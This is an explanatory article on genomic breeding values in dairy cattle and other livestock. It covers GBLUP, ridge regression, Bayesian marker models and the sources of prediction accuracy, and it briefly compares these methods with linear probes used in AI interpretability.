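# Genomic breeding values and linear probes as prediction without mechanism

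## What does it mean to predict merit without knowing the mechanism?

Genomic prediction is a statistical method that uses thousands of positions in an animal's DNA to estimate how good its genes are for a trait such as milk yield. Breeders of dairy cattle, pigs and poultry use the estimates to choose which animals to breed. The method gives each position a small weight and adds the weights up, although biologists know of hardly any positions that affect the trait. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a similar tool, the linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers from inside a neural network. It predicts a property of what the network is processing, such as whether a statement is deceptive. In both fields, people act on predictions that nobody can fully explain, while other researchers look for the explanation.

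Roger Hildreth, who milks 112 cows near York, takes an ear tissue sample from every Holstein heifer calf at one to five weeks old, according to Farmers Weekly's *Why genomics is a more accurate predictor of performance*. A laboratory reads the sample, and an evaluation centre predicts how the calf will perform, about two years before she gives milk. Hildreth sells the calves that do not fit his system. The test costs £30 and rearing a heifer costs £1,500, so he can afford some mistakes. None of this requires Hildreth, the laboratory or the evaluation centre to know what any gene does in an udder.

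### The vocabulary of breeding

A trait record is one measurement of a trait on one animal, such as the milk a cow gives in the 305 days after calving. It reflects her genes, but also her feed, her age, the weather and the skill of the farmer.

An animal's breeding value is the part of its genetic merit that it passes on additively, measured as a deviation from the population average. "Additively" means that each gene copy contributes its own amount regardless of which other gene copies accompany it. The benefit of a favourable combination of genes is excluded because the combination breaks up when the animal reproduces. If a bull with a breeding value of +600 kg of milk is mated to average cows, his daughters will give about 300 kg more than average, because each inherits half of his DNA. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), the non-profit that calculates the US evaluations, publishes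 this halved figure as the "predicted transmitting ability". A breeding value estimated using the animal's own DNA markers is called a genomic breeding value.

Heritability is the share of the variation in records that comes from differences in breeding value. It is around 0.4 for milk yield in dairy cattle and around 0.05 for clinical mastitis, an udder infection. A breeder can therefore learn very little about a cow's genes from her own mastitis record, and needs records from many other animals to make a useful estimate. Heritability describes a population in its surroundings, so a value of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of any one cow's milk is genetic.

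A marker is a position in the genome that varies between animals and is cheap for a laboratory to read. Most markers are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where some chromosomes carry one DNA letter and some another. At one SNP, for example, a calf may have two copies of the letter T, one copy or none. *CDCB Overview and System* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the US evaluation has used 69,200 markers since August 2024.

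A causal variant is a DNA difference that itself changes the trait. Papers often call its location a quantitative trait locus, or QTL. Breeders know some causal variants, mostly harmful ones with large effects. For example, a DNA test lets them avoid carriers of the mutation behind BLAD, an immune deficiency that kills Holstein calves. But for a trait like milk yield, the standard tests mostly miss the causal variants. A typical farm-animal SNP chip, the device that reads the markers, covers some 50,000 variants. Johnsson (2023) notes in *The big challenge for livestock genomics is to make sequence data pay* that it would take a lot of luck for these to include the causal ones, unless the chip's designers had added them deliberately.

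Markers are useful anyway because of linkage disequilibrium, the statistical association between variants at different positions in a population. Suppose a mutation that raises milk yield arose generations ago in one bull, on a chromosome with a T at a nearby marker. DNA passes from parent to offspring in long stretches, so his descendants mostly inherited the mutation and the T together. Cows with the T now tend to give more milk, though the T itself doesn't affect yield. The association weakens as chromosomes exchange pieces in each generation. In *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, Wiggans and Carrillo (2022) give this as the reason evaluation centres need a steady supply of new data to re-estimate the marker effects.

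The animals that supply those data, with both markers and trait records, form the reference population. CAFRE's *Genomics*, a guide from an agricultural college in Northern Ireland, points out that this population should include bad animals as well as good ones, since the model also has to learn which markers go with poor performance. The reference population for feed efficiency is small because measuring what a cow eats is expensive. Carrillo counts only 11,922 records of feed intake in the US system, against almost 112 million lactations. Those records can still be used to predict feed efficiency for every genotyped animal (one whose markers a laboratory has read).

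In breeding, accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true breeding values. Breeders never observe true breeding values, so they have to estimate the accuracy too. Farmers usually see the square of this correlation, called reliability. AHDB, the levy-funded body that advises British farmers, uses a reliability of 35% for a young bull without a genomic test, 65% for a young Holstein bull with one, and 85% for a bull whose first group of daughters has been milking. These correspond to accuracies of about 0.59, 0.81 and 0.92. By these figures, a DNA sample from a bull calf gives breeders much of the information they would otherwise wait years to get from his daughters.

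### From single genes to the whole genome

Breeders were improving their animals without knowing the mechanism long before they could read DNA. Johnsson (2023), in *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules*, describes an experiment in which researchers raised meat chickens from 1957, 1978 and 2005 breeding stock side by side on the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed on average 0.9 kg, 1.8 kg and 4.2 kg. The company behind the 2005 line did not adopt genomic selection until 2012, so all of that difference came from choosing parents without it. Jay Lush, one of the founders of scientific animal breeding, had already said that being unable to identify the genes was "almost no handicap" to a breeder. He thought a breeder who knew every gene would do much the same as one who knew only the heritability and roughly how the genes combined.

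When molecular genetics arrived, many researchers went looking for individual genes. Their plan, called marker-assisted selection, was to find the variants that affected a trait and breed from the animals that carried the useful ones. It worked against single harmful mutations but did much less for traits like milk yield. Goddard, Hayes and Meuwissen (2010), in *Genomic selection in livestock populations*, attribute the weaker results to the many quantitative trait loci (QTL) that affect a typical trait, because the gain from selecting on markers is nearly proportional to the share of genetic variation that those markers explain.

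The alternative was to use all the markers instead of choosing among them. The idea developed gradually during the 1990s, and Johnsson finds the term "genomic selection" in a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) set out the full method in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*. They simulated a population, placed causal variants between evenly spaced markers, and tried to predict the genetic values of the recorded animals' offspring. When the model included only the largest apparent effects, its accuracy was 0.32, partly because it overestimated those effects. Estimating every effect at once, assuming that each stretch of the genome matters about equally, raised the accuracy to 0.73. Methods that let some stretches matter more than others reached 0.85.

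They described their equal-effects assumption as "far from true" in the simulated population, but their method was still more than twice as accurate as the approach that targeted genes with large effects. A model can be wrong about where the causal variants lie and still rank animals well. However, simulated animals are simpler than real ones, and nobody could test the method on real animals in 2001 because the technology for reading so many markers did not yet exist, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America.

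The technology came largely out of the search for mechanisms. Johnsson points out that reference genomes and SNP chips grew from a decades-long effort to locate causal variants, and that breeders then used the chips to predict merit without needing to find any. The first widely used cattle chip read 54,001 SNPs, and official US genomic evaluations for Holsteins and Jerseys began in January 2009. Within three years, young bulls chosen on a genomic test made up 48% of the bulls in US artificial insemination, and after ten years 73%, according to *Association of pedigree indexes and genomic breeding values*, a study of Polish Holstein–Friesian cows that reviews the American experience.

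Net merit is an index of the lifetime profit a breeder can expect from an animal's genes. Wiggans and Carrillo report that among marketed Holstein bulls it rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, by $40 a year from 2005 to 2009, and by $85 a year for bulls that entered service from 2011. This is a before-and-after comparison, and progress was already speeding up before genomic evaluation began. They credit the doubling mainly to shorter generations, because breeders no longer wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before using him widely. By June 2026 the US database held genotypes from 13 million animals, 93% of them female, according to CDCB's *National Cooperator Database*. Carrillo lists a basic fee of $8 for a female.

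### Activations, probes and mechanisms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. A large language model computes thousands of them at every layer for each fragment of text it reads. Anyone who runs the model can record them exactly, but a single activation seldom has a meaning a person could name.

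A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained on labelled examples to predict a property. To build one for deception, a researcher gathers statements labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on each, records the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. The researcher doesn't need a theory of how the model produces either kind of statement.

Mechanistic understanding explains which parts produce an outcome and how, and is tested by changing those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal. One of its examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers who took the network apart found that it solved the problem with a Fourier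 transform, a wave-based technique that a person would not use for this task.

### Prediction, causation and mechanism

People who say that a score "works" may mean that it predicts the outcome, that what it measures causes the outcome, or that the mechanism is known, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to check, because someone can write the scores down in advance and compare them with what happens. Toghiani, VanRaden and colleagues (2024) did this in *Validating genomic predictions for economic traits in purebred US dairy heifers*. They took the predictions on file in August 2021 for heifer calves born from 2019 onwards, 949,904 of them Holsteins, and compared them with how the animals had performed by August 2023, after their first lactation. The usual prediction for a calf without a DNA test is the average of her parents' breeding values. The genomic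 predictions did between 33% and 142% better than that average for yield, fertility, health and several other traits in Holsteins and Jerseys, and this result would stand even if none of the markers on the chip had any biological effect.

A causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened. If a laboratory changed the T in the earlier example to another letter and edited nothing else, the cow's milk would stay the same, so the marker is not a cause. But her true breeding value is by definition the summed effect of her genes, and a cow with a higher one gives more milk because of it. A genomic breeding value therefore estimates a causal quantity using markers that are mostly not causes themselves.

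In humans, comparing siblings can test whether such a score reflects the effects of DNA. The human counterpart of a genomic breeding value is a polygenic score, a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants. A score for height could in principle predict well by identifying families who eat well. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (Raben, Lello and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports tests on siblings, who grow up in much the same home and differ genetically because each inherited a random share of their parents' DNA. When two siblings differed in height by two inches or more, the taller one had the higher score about 80% of the time, and the score was almost as accurate between siblings as between strangers. This is good evidence that DNA at or near the scored positions affects height, but it does not identify the variants responsible or show what they do in a growing bone.

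Knowing the mechanism requires tracing the path from the variant through proteins and tissues to the trait, and confirming it by intervening along the way. That knowledge does not always make prediction possible. Biologists can explain bovine leukocyte adhesion deficiency (BLAD) in molecular detail, but the explanation does not help them rank healthy calves for milk production.

It is just as easy to mistake a probe's predictive success for evidence of mechanism. Reliable detection of deceptive statements shows only that the probe predicts well. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output, and they would use probes only to suggest which parts of a network to test causally. They also say that correlation alone may sometimes be acceptable, provided that it still holds in the cases where people use the probe. Dairy breeders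 accept correlations on much the same condition, and they re-estimate their marker effects so that their predictions stay accurate.

Raben and colleagues themselves compare genomic prediction to machine learning, which they say can often solve a problem without laying out the mechanisms between input and output in a form people can understand. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its millions of connection strengths contain no guide to strategy that a person could read. Similarly, their height predictor uses about 22,000 SNPs and reaches a correlation of 0.64 with actual height, but the role of those SNPs in the body's chemistry remains to be worked out. They expect that to take much longer than the prediction did.

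The comparison between the height predictor and AlphaGo is fair up to a point, but what we don't understand is different in each case. The height predictor is a sum that a patient person could do by hand. Nobody can follow the biology between the DNA and the height, but that biology isn't part of the predictor. With AlphaGo, the rules of the game are simple and completely known, and the program's own computation is hard to follow. A linear probe combines the two situations, because its formula is as simple as the height predictor's but the numbers it adds up come from a network at least as hard to follow as AlphaGo's.

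## How does GBLUP turn markers into a breeding value?

GBLUP (genomic best linear unbiased prediction) predicts an animal's breeding value from the trait records of other animals, weighted by how closely their markers resemble its own. It adapts an older method, BLUP, which the geneticist Charles Henderson designed to work from pedigrees. Breeders widely adopted BLUP in the mid-1970s, once computers could handle the calculations (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From linear models to deep learning*). Henderson's method uses a table of expected relationships, in which a cow and her calf score 0.5 and two half-siblings score 0.25. In 2008 Paul VanRaden proposed calculating that table from markers instead, and the rest of the method could stay almost the same.

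### Measuring similarity

The model for the trait records is

y = 1μ + g + e

Here y is the list of records, one for each animal, μ is the population mean, and 1 is a column of ones that gives every animal the same mean. The breeding values are in g, and the residuals, everything else that affected each record, are in e. Real evaluations add terms for things like herd and season. GBLUP treats the breeding values and residuals as random draws with variances σ²g and σ²e. It also assumes animals with similar markers tend to have similar breeding values. The covariance between two animals' breeding values is σ²g multiplied by their entry in the genomic relationship matrix, G.

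To build G, the analyst takes each animal's count (0, 1 or 2) of one chosen allele, or version of the DNA letter, at each marker and subtracts the population average, 2p, where p is the frequency of that allele. The matrix W holds these codes, with a row for each animal and a column for each marker. VanRaden's formula is

G = WW′ / (2Σp(1−p))

The product WW′ compares every pair of animals by multiplying their codes at each marker and adding up the results. At a given marker, the result is positive if both animals have more copies than average or both have fewer, and negative if one has more and the other fewer. Sharing a rare allele adds more to the sum. Two animals with two copies each add 2.25 if the allele has a frequency of 0.25, but only 1 if its frequency is 0.5. The divisor puts the sum on the same scale as pedigree relationships, so an animal that is not inbred has a relationship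 of about 1 with itself.

Because the codes are deviations from the average, the entries of G also average zero, and many of them are negative. A negative entry means two animals are less alike than a typical pair. Some analysts replace these entries with zeros. *Bases for Genomic Prediction* (Legarra, Lourenco and Vitezica, 2024) calls this "a serious conceptual error". Evidence from dissimilar animals is also useful, as the worked example below shows.

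### The prediction formula and shrinkage

Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013), in *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, write the prediction for animal i in this form:

ĝᵢ = Gᵢ (G + λI)⁻¹ (y − 1μ̂)

A hat marks an estimate. The last bracket contains the records as deviations from the estimated mean. Gᵢ is the row of relationships between animal i and the training animals, and animal i does not need a record of its own. The matrix I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With VanRaden's scaling of G, λ is σ²e/σ²g, the ratio of residual to genetic variance.

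If a cow's own record is the only one available and her relationship with herself is 1, the formula divides her deviation from the mean by 1 + λ. Milk yield has a heritability of 0.4, so λ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a cow that gave 1,000 kg more than average gets a predicted breeding value of +400 kg. Clinical mastitis has a heritability of 0.05, so λ is 19 and the predicted breeding value is only 5% of her deviation. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is strong when records are noisy and weakens as informative records accumulate.

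The matrix inverse also accounts for overlap between records. Ten full sisters share many gene copies, so their records contain less information about a calf than records from ten relatives who are equally close to the calf but unrelated to each other.

### The same prediction from marker effects

The other way to use the markers is to estimate an effect for each one and add the effects up. This replaces g in the model with Wa, where a is the list of marker effects. Ordinary least squares, which picks the effects that fit the records best, has no unique solution here because with 50,000 markers and 1,000 records, countless sets of effects fit the records perfectly.

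Keeping only the statistically significant markers doesn't solve the problem. Legarra and colleagues consider a causal variant that explains 1% of the variation in a trait and has a marker that tracks it perfectly. In a population of 1,000 animals, a test strict enough for 50,000 markers would detect it only 4% of the time. The markers that do pass such a test tend to be those whose effects were overestimated by chance. A marker that really explains 0.5% of the variation will appear to explain 2.7% if it passes, so 40 such markers could seem to explain all the variation when they really explain 20% of it.

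Ridge regression keeps every marker and penalises large effects. It chooses the effects that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λₘ, times the sum of the squared effects. The solution is

â = (W′W + λₘI)⁻¹ W′(y − 1μ̂)

Breeders call this SNP-BLUP. They set λₘ to σ²e/σ²a, where σ²a is the variance of the marker effects, and they usually get σ²a by dividing the genetic variance σ²g by 2Σp(1−p). The penalty is therefore λ multiplied by 2Σp(1−p), which is large for a real chip. In a set of mouse data that Legarra and colleagues use, 2Σp(1−p) is 3,782, so a trait with a λ of 1.5 would have a marker penalty of about 5,700. Such a penalty shrinks single effects drastically. Legarra and colleagues illustrate this with a true effect of 7 that is estimated as 0.3. The sum over thousands of markers can still be accurate, because neighbouring markers share the effect of a causal variant between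 them.

SNP-BLUP and GBLUP give identical predictions if they use the same codes, allele frequencies and variances. The proof takes two lines. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

W′(WW′ + λₘI) = (W′W + λₘI)W′

since both sides equal W′WW′ + λₘW′. Multiplying by the two inverses then gives

(W′W + λₘI)⁻¹W′ = W′(WW′ + λₘI)⁻¹

The left side is the ridge solution for the marker effects. The right side first finds a weight for each animal and then converts the weights into marker effects. Multiplying either side by a candidate's codes and the records gives her predicted breeding value. The practical difference is that SNP-BLUP has one equation for each marker and GBLUP has one for each animal.

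### A worked example

Suppose there are only two markers, both with an allele frequency of 0.5. An animal's code at each marker is then 1 for two copies of the counted allele, 0 for one and −1 for none. Three training animals have records, shown here as deviations from a known mean.

| Animal | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

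The divisor 2Σp(1−p) is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, so G is WW′ and the two penalties λ and λₘ are equal. We set both to 2, which corresponds to a heritability of one third. The candidate is a calf with codes (1, 0) and no record.

For the marker route, W′W has 3 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and W′y is 4 for each marker. Adding the penalty of 2 to the diagonal gives two equations:

5a₁ + a₂ = 4
a₁ + 5a₂ = 4

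Both effects are 2/3, so the calf's prediction is 1 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 2/3. The penalty shrinks each effect by a third. Without it, the diagonal entries would be 3 instead of 5, both effects would be 1, and the model would fit all three records exactly.

For the animal route, A and B each have a relationship of 2 with themselves, −2 with each other and 0 with C, and C has a relationship of 2 with itself. Adding λ to the diagonal gives three equations for the animal weights:

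4c₁ − 2c₂ = 2
−2c₁ + 4c₂ = −2
4c₃ = 0

The weights are 1/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 0 for C. The calf's relationships with the three animals are 1, −1 and 1, so her prediction is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2/3, the same as before.

These animal weights already include the records. In terms of the records themselves, the prediction is 1/6 of A's record, minus 1/6 of B's, plus 1/4 of C's. B's poor record raises the calf's prediction because B is her opposite at the first marker. C's record contributes nothing only because it is average. If it had been +4, the calf's prediction would have been higher by 1.

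Multiplying each animal's weight by its code for a marker and adding the products recovers that marker's effect. For the first marker, this is 1 × 1/3 + (−1) × (−1/3) + 1 × 0 = 2/3. To save work, evaluation centres can run the full GBLUP analysis only occasionally, convert the result into marker effects, and use those effects to score each new batch of calves.

### In what sense the prediction is unbiased

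The word "unbiased" in the name seems to contradict the shrinkage. Suppose both marker effects in the example are really 1, so the calf's true breeding value is also 1. If we recorded A, B and C many times, with fresh residuals each time, the calf's average prediction would be 2/3, a third below its true breeding value.

Gianola (2021) explains in *Opinionated Views on Genome-Assisted Inference and Prediction During a Pandemic* that "unbiased" means different things in estimation and prediction. His example is Charlie, a bull with one fixed breeding value. Ridge regression is biased for Charlie himself but unbiased over all the Charlies, with different genotypes, that the population could have produced. In the two-marker example, the model treats the marker effects as draws from a distribution centred on zero. Effects of −1 are therefore as likely as effects of 1, and with effects of −1 the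 calf's prediction would be too high by a third. Over all possible effects, the average prediction equals the average true breeding value.

That is a weak guarantee, because predicting the population average for every animal would also satisfy it. If GBLUP's assumptions hold and its variances are right, its prediction is also the expected breeding value given the records, so animals with a prediction of +400 kg will have true breeding values that average +400 kg. Unshrunk estimates do not have this property. An animal at the top of an unshrunk ranking is probably there partly by luck, so buyers would on average get an animal whose true breeding value is lower than its estimate.

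The "best" in the name refers to the size of the errors, and here too some bias can reduce them. Legarra and colleagues simulate a marker with a true effect of 0.2, estimated from ten records with a residual variance of 1. The plain average of the ten records is unbiased, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.32. Halving that average centres it on 0.1 instead of 0.2, but reduces the typical error to 0.19. Gianola warns that removing the bias from genomic predictions would probably make them worse for the same reason.

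### Other assumptions about marker effects

GBLUP assumes that all marker effects come from one normal distribution, which makes a very large effect implausible from the start. If one gene has a large effect, the model shrinks that effect too much. A family of Bayesian methods makes different prior assumptions about which effects are plausible.

| Method | Assumption about a marker's effect |
|---|---|
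| GBLUP, SNP-BLUP | Normal, with the same variance for every marker |
| BayesA | Normal, with a separate variance for each marker |
| BayesB | Zero with a fixed probability π, otherwise as in BayesA |
| BayesCπ | Zero with a probability π estimated from the data, otherwise normal with one shared variance |
| BayesR | In one of four classes: zero, small, medium or large |

In BayesR, the analyst fixes the variance of each class and uses the data to estimate which class each marker probably belongs to. *Integrating Significant SNPs Identified by GWAS for Genomic Prediction* (2025), a study of Suhuai pigs, sets the variances of the three non-zero classes at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 of the total genetic variance. A typical effect in the top class is therefore ten times as large as one in the lowest non-zero class.

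All the methods except GBLUP let a few markers keep large effects and shrink the rest more strongly. Gianola calls ridge regression "social democrat" because it makes the marker effects similar.

This flexibility requires more computation. The Bayesian models usually have no direct solution, so programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, drawing thousands of plausible sets of marker effects one after another and averaging them. Habier, Fernando and colleagues (2011), in *Extension of the bayesian alphabet for genomic selection*, ran 50,000 to 200,000 rounds for each analysis of 40,764 markers.

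BayesA and BayesB estimate each marker's variance from that marker's effect alone, so their results continue to depend on the starting assumptions however many animals have records. Gianola, de los Campos and colleagues (2009), in *Additive Genetic Variability and the Bayesian Alphabet*, compare giving each marker its own variance to assuming that every Holstein bull comes from a different population with its own variance. BayesCπ reduces the dependence on starting assumptions by sharing one variance among all the markers that have an effect.

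The benefit of the extra flexibility depends mostly on the number of causal variants. *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation* (2011) compares the methods on simulated animals with 60,000 markers. With 100 causal variants, BayesB reached an accuracy of 0.82 and GBLUP 0.56. With 1,000 variants the figures were 0.65 and 0.59, and with 10,000 they were 0.57 and 0.58. BayesB did better when its assumption that most markers have no effect was close to the truth, and was only 0.01 less accurate than GBLUP when that assumption was wrong.

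The methods differed less in real cattle. Habier and colleagues trained the models on up to 6,500 Holstein bulls and tested them on 113 older, distantly related bulls. With the full training set, GBLUP had an accuracy of 0.51 for fat yield, and the Bayesian methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. For milk yield, GBLUP and the best Bayesian method both had an accuracy of 0.48, while BayesB had 0.40. A sample of 113 bulls is too small to establish differences of a few hundredths, but the pattern fits their conclusion that fat yield has more variants with large effects.

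The same comparison shows why it is risky to infer biology from these models. For milk yield, BayesCπ gave effects to about 2,600 markers at a time. BayesDπ, a variant that gives each marker its own variance, used about 14,800, and GBLUP used all of them. The accuracies were 0.43, 0.47 and 0.48. Since models can predict almost equally well with marker counts that differ more than fivefold, accurate prediction is poor evidence of how many markers matter. Legarra and colleagues similarly say that BayesCπ cannot identify the set of markers that control a trait, because many different sets fit the data.

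### Animals without a DNA test

Ordinary GBLUP can only use animals with known markers, but most animals with useful records have never been genotyped. Legarra and colleagues mention the Manech Tête Rousse, a French dairy sheep breed with about 3,000 genotyped rams in a pedigree of about 500,000 animals. Rams give no milk, so the information about their genes for milk has to come from female relatives, few of which have been genotyped. One solution was to use a pedigree analysis to condense the relatives' records into one figure for each genotyped male, then run GBLUP on those figures as if they were the males' own records.

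Single-step GBLUP puts all the animals into one analysis. Lourenco, Legarra and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Step Genomic Evaluations from Theory to Practice*, give this as the main reason it became standard in livestock breeding. The method replaces G with a combined matrix, H, that covers every animal in the pedigree. For two genotyped animals, H contains their genomic relationship. For other pairs, it starts from the pedigree relationship and adjusts it using marker data from their genotyped relatives.

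Suppose a bull has a calf with each of two cows. Neither cow has a DNA test, and the pedigree lists them as unrelated. If the two calves have nearly identical markers, the cows must have passed on very similar DNA, and H will show the cows as related. Records from one cow's family then help predict the other cow's breeding value.

H is complicated, but the equations need only its inverse, which is simple. H⁻¹ is A⁻¹, the inverse of the pedigree matrix, with G⁻¹ − A₂₂⁻¹ added to the entries for genotyped animals. A₂₂ is the part of A that covers those animals.

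The two sources of information have to be on the same scale. Pedigree relationships start from the founders, whereas G usually measures similarity against the average of the genotyped animals. Those animals tend to be recent and to come from selected parents, so their average breeding value is higher than the founders'. Zhang and colleagues warn that a mismatch typically inflates or deflates the predictions, so the "unbiased" property fails in practice. A common correction rescales G and adds a constant to every entry so that its averages match those of A₂₂.

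In the studies that *Comparison of alternative approaches to single-trait genomic prediction* (2017) reviews, methods that include ungenotyped animals are about as accurate as methods limited to genotyped ones, or more accurate. South Korea's national evaluation of Hanwoo beef cattle began with a multi-stage GBLUP and later switched to the single-step version (*Recent progress in genomic prediction for Hanwoo cattle*, 2025).

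### Why breeders mostly kept the simple model

In an August 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues still describe linear models like GBLUP as the industry standard, ahead of Bayesian methods and machine learning. One reason is that the advantage of Bayesian methods tends to shrink as data accumulate. *Accuracy of genomic BLUP when considering a genomic relationship matrix* (2019) explains that selecting markers helps with a small data set because it leaves fewer effects to estimate. A large data set has enough records to estimate the effects of most chromosome segments, including the unimportant ones.

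Some of the advantage remains. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 16,000 Chinese Holsteins in which BayesR predicted production traits more accurately than GBLUP, especially milk fat and protein, where known genes have large effects. *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* (2016) reports a similar result for egg weight in laying hens. One region of chromosome 4 has a large effect on that trait, and BayesB and BayesC (BayesCπ with a fixed π) predicted it more accurately than GBLUP, with accuracy that held up better over generations.

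For a breeding company, these gains have to justify replacing a system that already works. BLUP software existed long before SNP chips, and switching to GBLUP or its single-step version mainly meant giving the software a different relationship matrix. Extensions that breeders had developed over decades, such as models for several traits at once or for a mother's influence on her young, carried over directly. Evaluation centres also have to publish results on schedule for very large numbers of animals, which is hard with a method that needs tens of thousands of rounds of sampling. Gianola sees little scope for the Bayesian models in routine evaluations, though he allows for exceptions.

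Dairy evaluations often use a compromise, also devised by VanRaden, that starts from SNP-BLUP but shrinks markers with unusually large estimated effects less. After each round of calculation, the program multiplies the standard variance for a marker by c raised to the power (s − 2), where s is the size of the marker's estimated effect in standard deviations and c is a constant between 1, which gives ordinary SNP-BLUP, and 1.25. When c is 1.25, an effect of 2.5 standard deviations raises the marker's variance by 12%. Legarra and colleagues describe the method as fast and stable. It converges in a few rounds and shrinks large effects less than SNP-BLUP does, much as BayesA does.

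## What does the model pick up, if not the causal genes?

Genomic prediction models pick up family relationships as well as linkage disequilibrium between markers and causal variants. Breeders at first attributed the models' accuracy to linkage disequilibrium alone. In *The Impact of Genetic Relationship Information on Genome-Assisted Breeding Values*, Habier, Fernando and Dekkers (2007) simulated animals whose markers had no association with the causal variants, and the models still predicted breeding values with an accuracy above zero. This was possible because the markers reflected which animals were related, and relatives tend to have similar breeding values. Habier and colleagues found the effect was strongest for ridge regression, which is equivalent to GBLUP, and recommended BayesB instead.

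### Kinship, cosegregation and linkage disequilibrium

Kinship is the simplest of the three kinds of information in markers. Two heifers with the same father have an expected relationship of 0.25 at every position in the genome, including on chromosomes that have not been genotyped. A marker on chromosome 1 that helps identify them as half-sisters therefore carries some information about a causal variant on chromosome 20. But two full sisters have the same expected relationship with every other animal, so kinship alone cannot be used to predict which of them has the higher breeding value.

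Cosegregation can distinguish between sisters because it concerns which stretches of DNA each one inherited. A bull has two copies of each chromosome and passes on long stretches of one or the other. If the daughters who inherited one version of a stretch give more milk, a new calf of his with the same version probably will too. This works only within the family, because in another bull's family the same marker letter may accompany the worse version of the causal variant.

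Linkage disequilibrium holds across families. In *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, Habier and colleagues measure it only among the founders, the animals at the top of the pedigree, and count everything after them as cosegregation or kinship. The boundary between linkage disequilibrium and the other two depends on how far back the pedigree goes, since an association among the founders itself comes from inheritance in earlier generations.

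They then simulated cattle to see how much each source contributes. The animals had 29 chromosomes with 20 causal variants on each, 47,831 markers, and a trait with a heritability of 0.5. The training set contained 1,001 animals in 143 half-sib families, including seven half-siblings of each candidate for selection. GBLUP had an accuracy of 0.56 with all three sources available, and 0.47 for candidates with no relatives in the training set, which leaves only linkage disequilibrium.

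To isolate kinship, they moved the causal variants to chromosomes without markers and simulated those chromosomes separately, so that no marker could stand in for a causal variant. The accuracy was still about 0.22. Cosegregation added very little in cattle, because each candidate had few half-siblings and the training set mixed many families. (The separate accuracies do not add up to 0.56 because the sources overlap.)

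Predicting from an ordinary pedigree would have made better use of the kinship. By the standard formula, seven half-siblings with records give an accuracy of 0.35 at this heritability. Markers measure kinship with some error, so animals unrelated to the candidate can look slightly related, and their records add noise to the prediction. The 47,831 markers captured kinship only as well as about 2,000 independent markers with two equally common alleles would have. A larger training set contains more unrelated animals, so the accuracy from kinship fell as the set grew, while the accuracy from linkage disequilibrium rose. Candidates with relatives in the training set had an accuracy 0.21 higher than candidates without when the set had 98 animals, and 0.05 higher when it had 1,995.

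The balance was very different in simulated maize, where each plant had 30 close relatives in a training set of 450. When the causal variants were on chromosomes without markers, the accuracy was 0.56, as high as the cattle reached with all sources of information available. Cosegregation raised it to about 0.65, and linkage disequilibrium added only a little more. An accuracy of 0.56 can therefore come from a model that tracks causal variants fairly well or from one that captures only family relationships.

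A model that relies on kinship gives siblings similar predictions, so a few families fill the top of its ranking, and breeding from those animals increases inbreeding. In the simulated cattle, the correlation between half-siblings' predictions was 0.81 when the model was trained on 98 animals and 0.37 when it was trained on 1,995. It was 0.29 when the predictions relied on linkage disequilibrium alone.

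The sources also differ in how long they last. When the maize model had to rely on kinship and cosegregation, its accuracy within families fell by 0.17 in the next generation, because chromosomes had exchanged pieces, which broke up the long stretches, while the accuracy from linkage disequilibrium stayed the same.

### How much of the accuracy is kinship in real cattle?

Researchers can't move a real bull's causal variants to another chromosome, so they have to estimate the contributions indirectly. Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, used 3,863 German Holstein bulls. They trained models on about 2,096 bulls at a time and varied how closely those bulls were related to the test bulls. Both the genomic and the pedigree predictions became less accurate as the relationships became more distant. The researchers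 extrapolated to the point where a pedigree would predict nothing, and attributed the remaining genomic accuracy to linkage disequilibrium.

For fat yield, GBLUP had an accuracy of about 0.65 when the test bulls had close relatives in the training set, and an estimated 0.38 from linkage disequilibrium alone. For milk yield, the estimated accuracy from linkage disequilibrium was only 0.21 for GBLUP, against 0.41 for BayesB. The corresponding figures in the 2007 simulations were higher, at about 0.7 in total and 0.55 from linkage disequilibrium. The German estimates are rough because they extrapolate from four levels of relatedness, and they include some associations that would be classed as cosegregation under the 2013 definitions. Even so, much of GBLUP's accuracy in those bulls appears to have come from their relatedness to the training set.

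Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. Johnsson contrasts the simulated cattle, where most of the accuracy came from linkage disequilibrium, with a 2013 study by Wientjes and colleagues, who created artificial selection candidates that had no close relatives in the reference population but matched real animals in allele frequencies, linkage disequilibrium or whole chromosomes. The expected accuracy was much higher for the real animals than for any of the artificial ones, so they concluded that close relationship mattered most. Sun, Fernando and Dekkers (2016), in *Contributions of linkage disequilibrium and co-segregation information*, suggest that for close relatives the accuracy may come mainly from kinship and cosegregation, because the older associations between markers and causal variants are weak.

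What the model picks up probably depends on which animals are in the reference population. When a young bull's father and brothers all have records there, the model can use those records to predict his breeding value. The same model may have no records from close relatives for a bull imported from another country.

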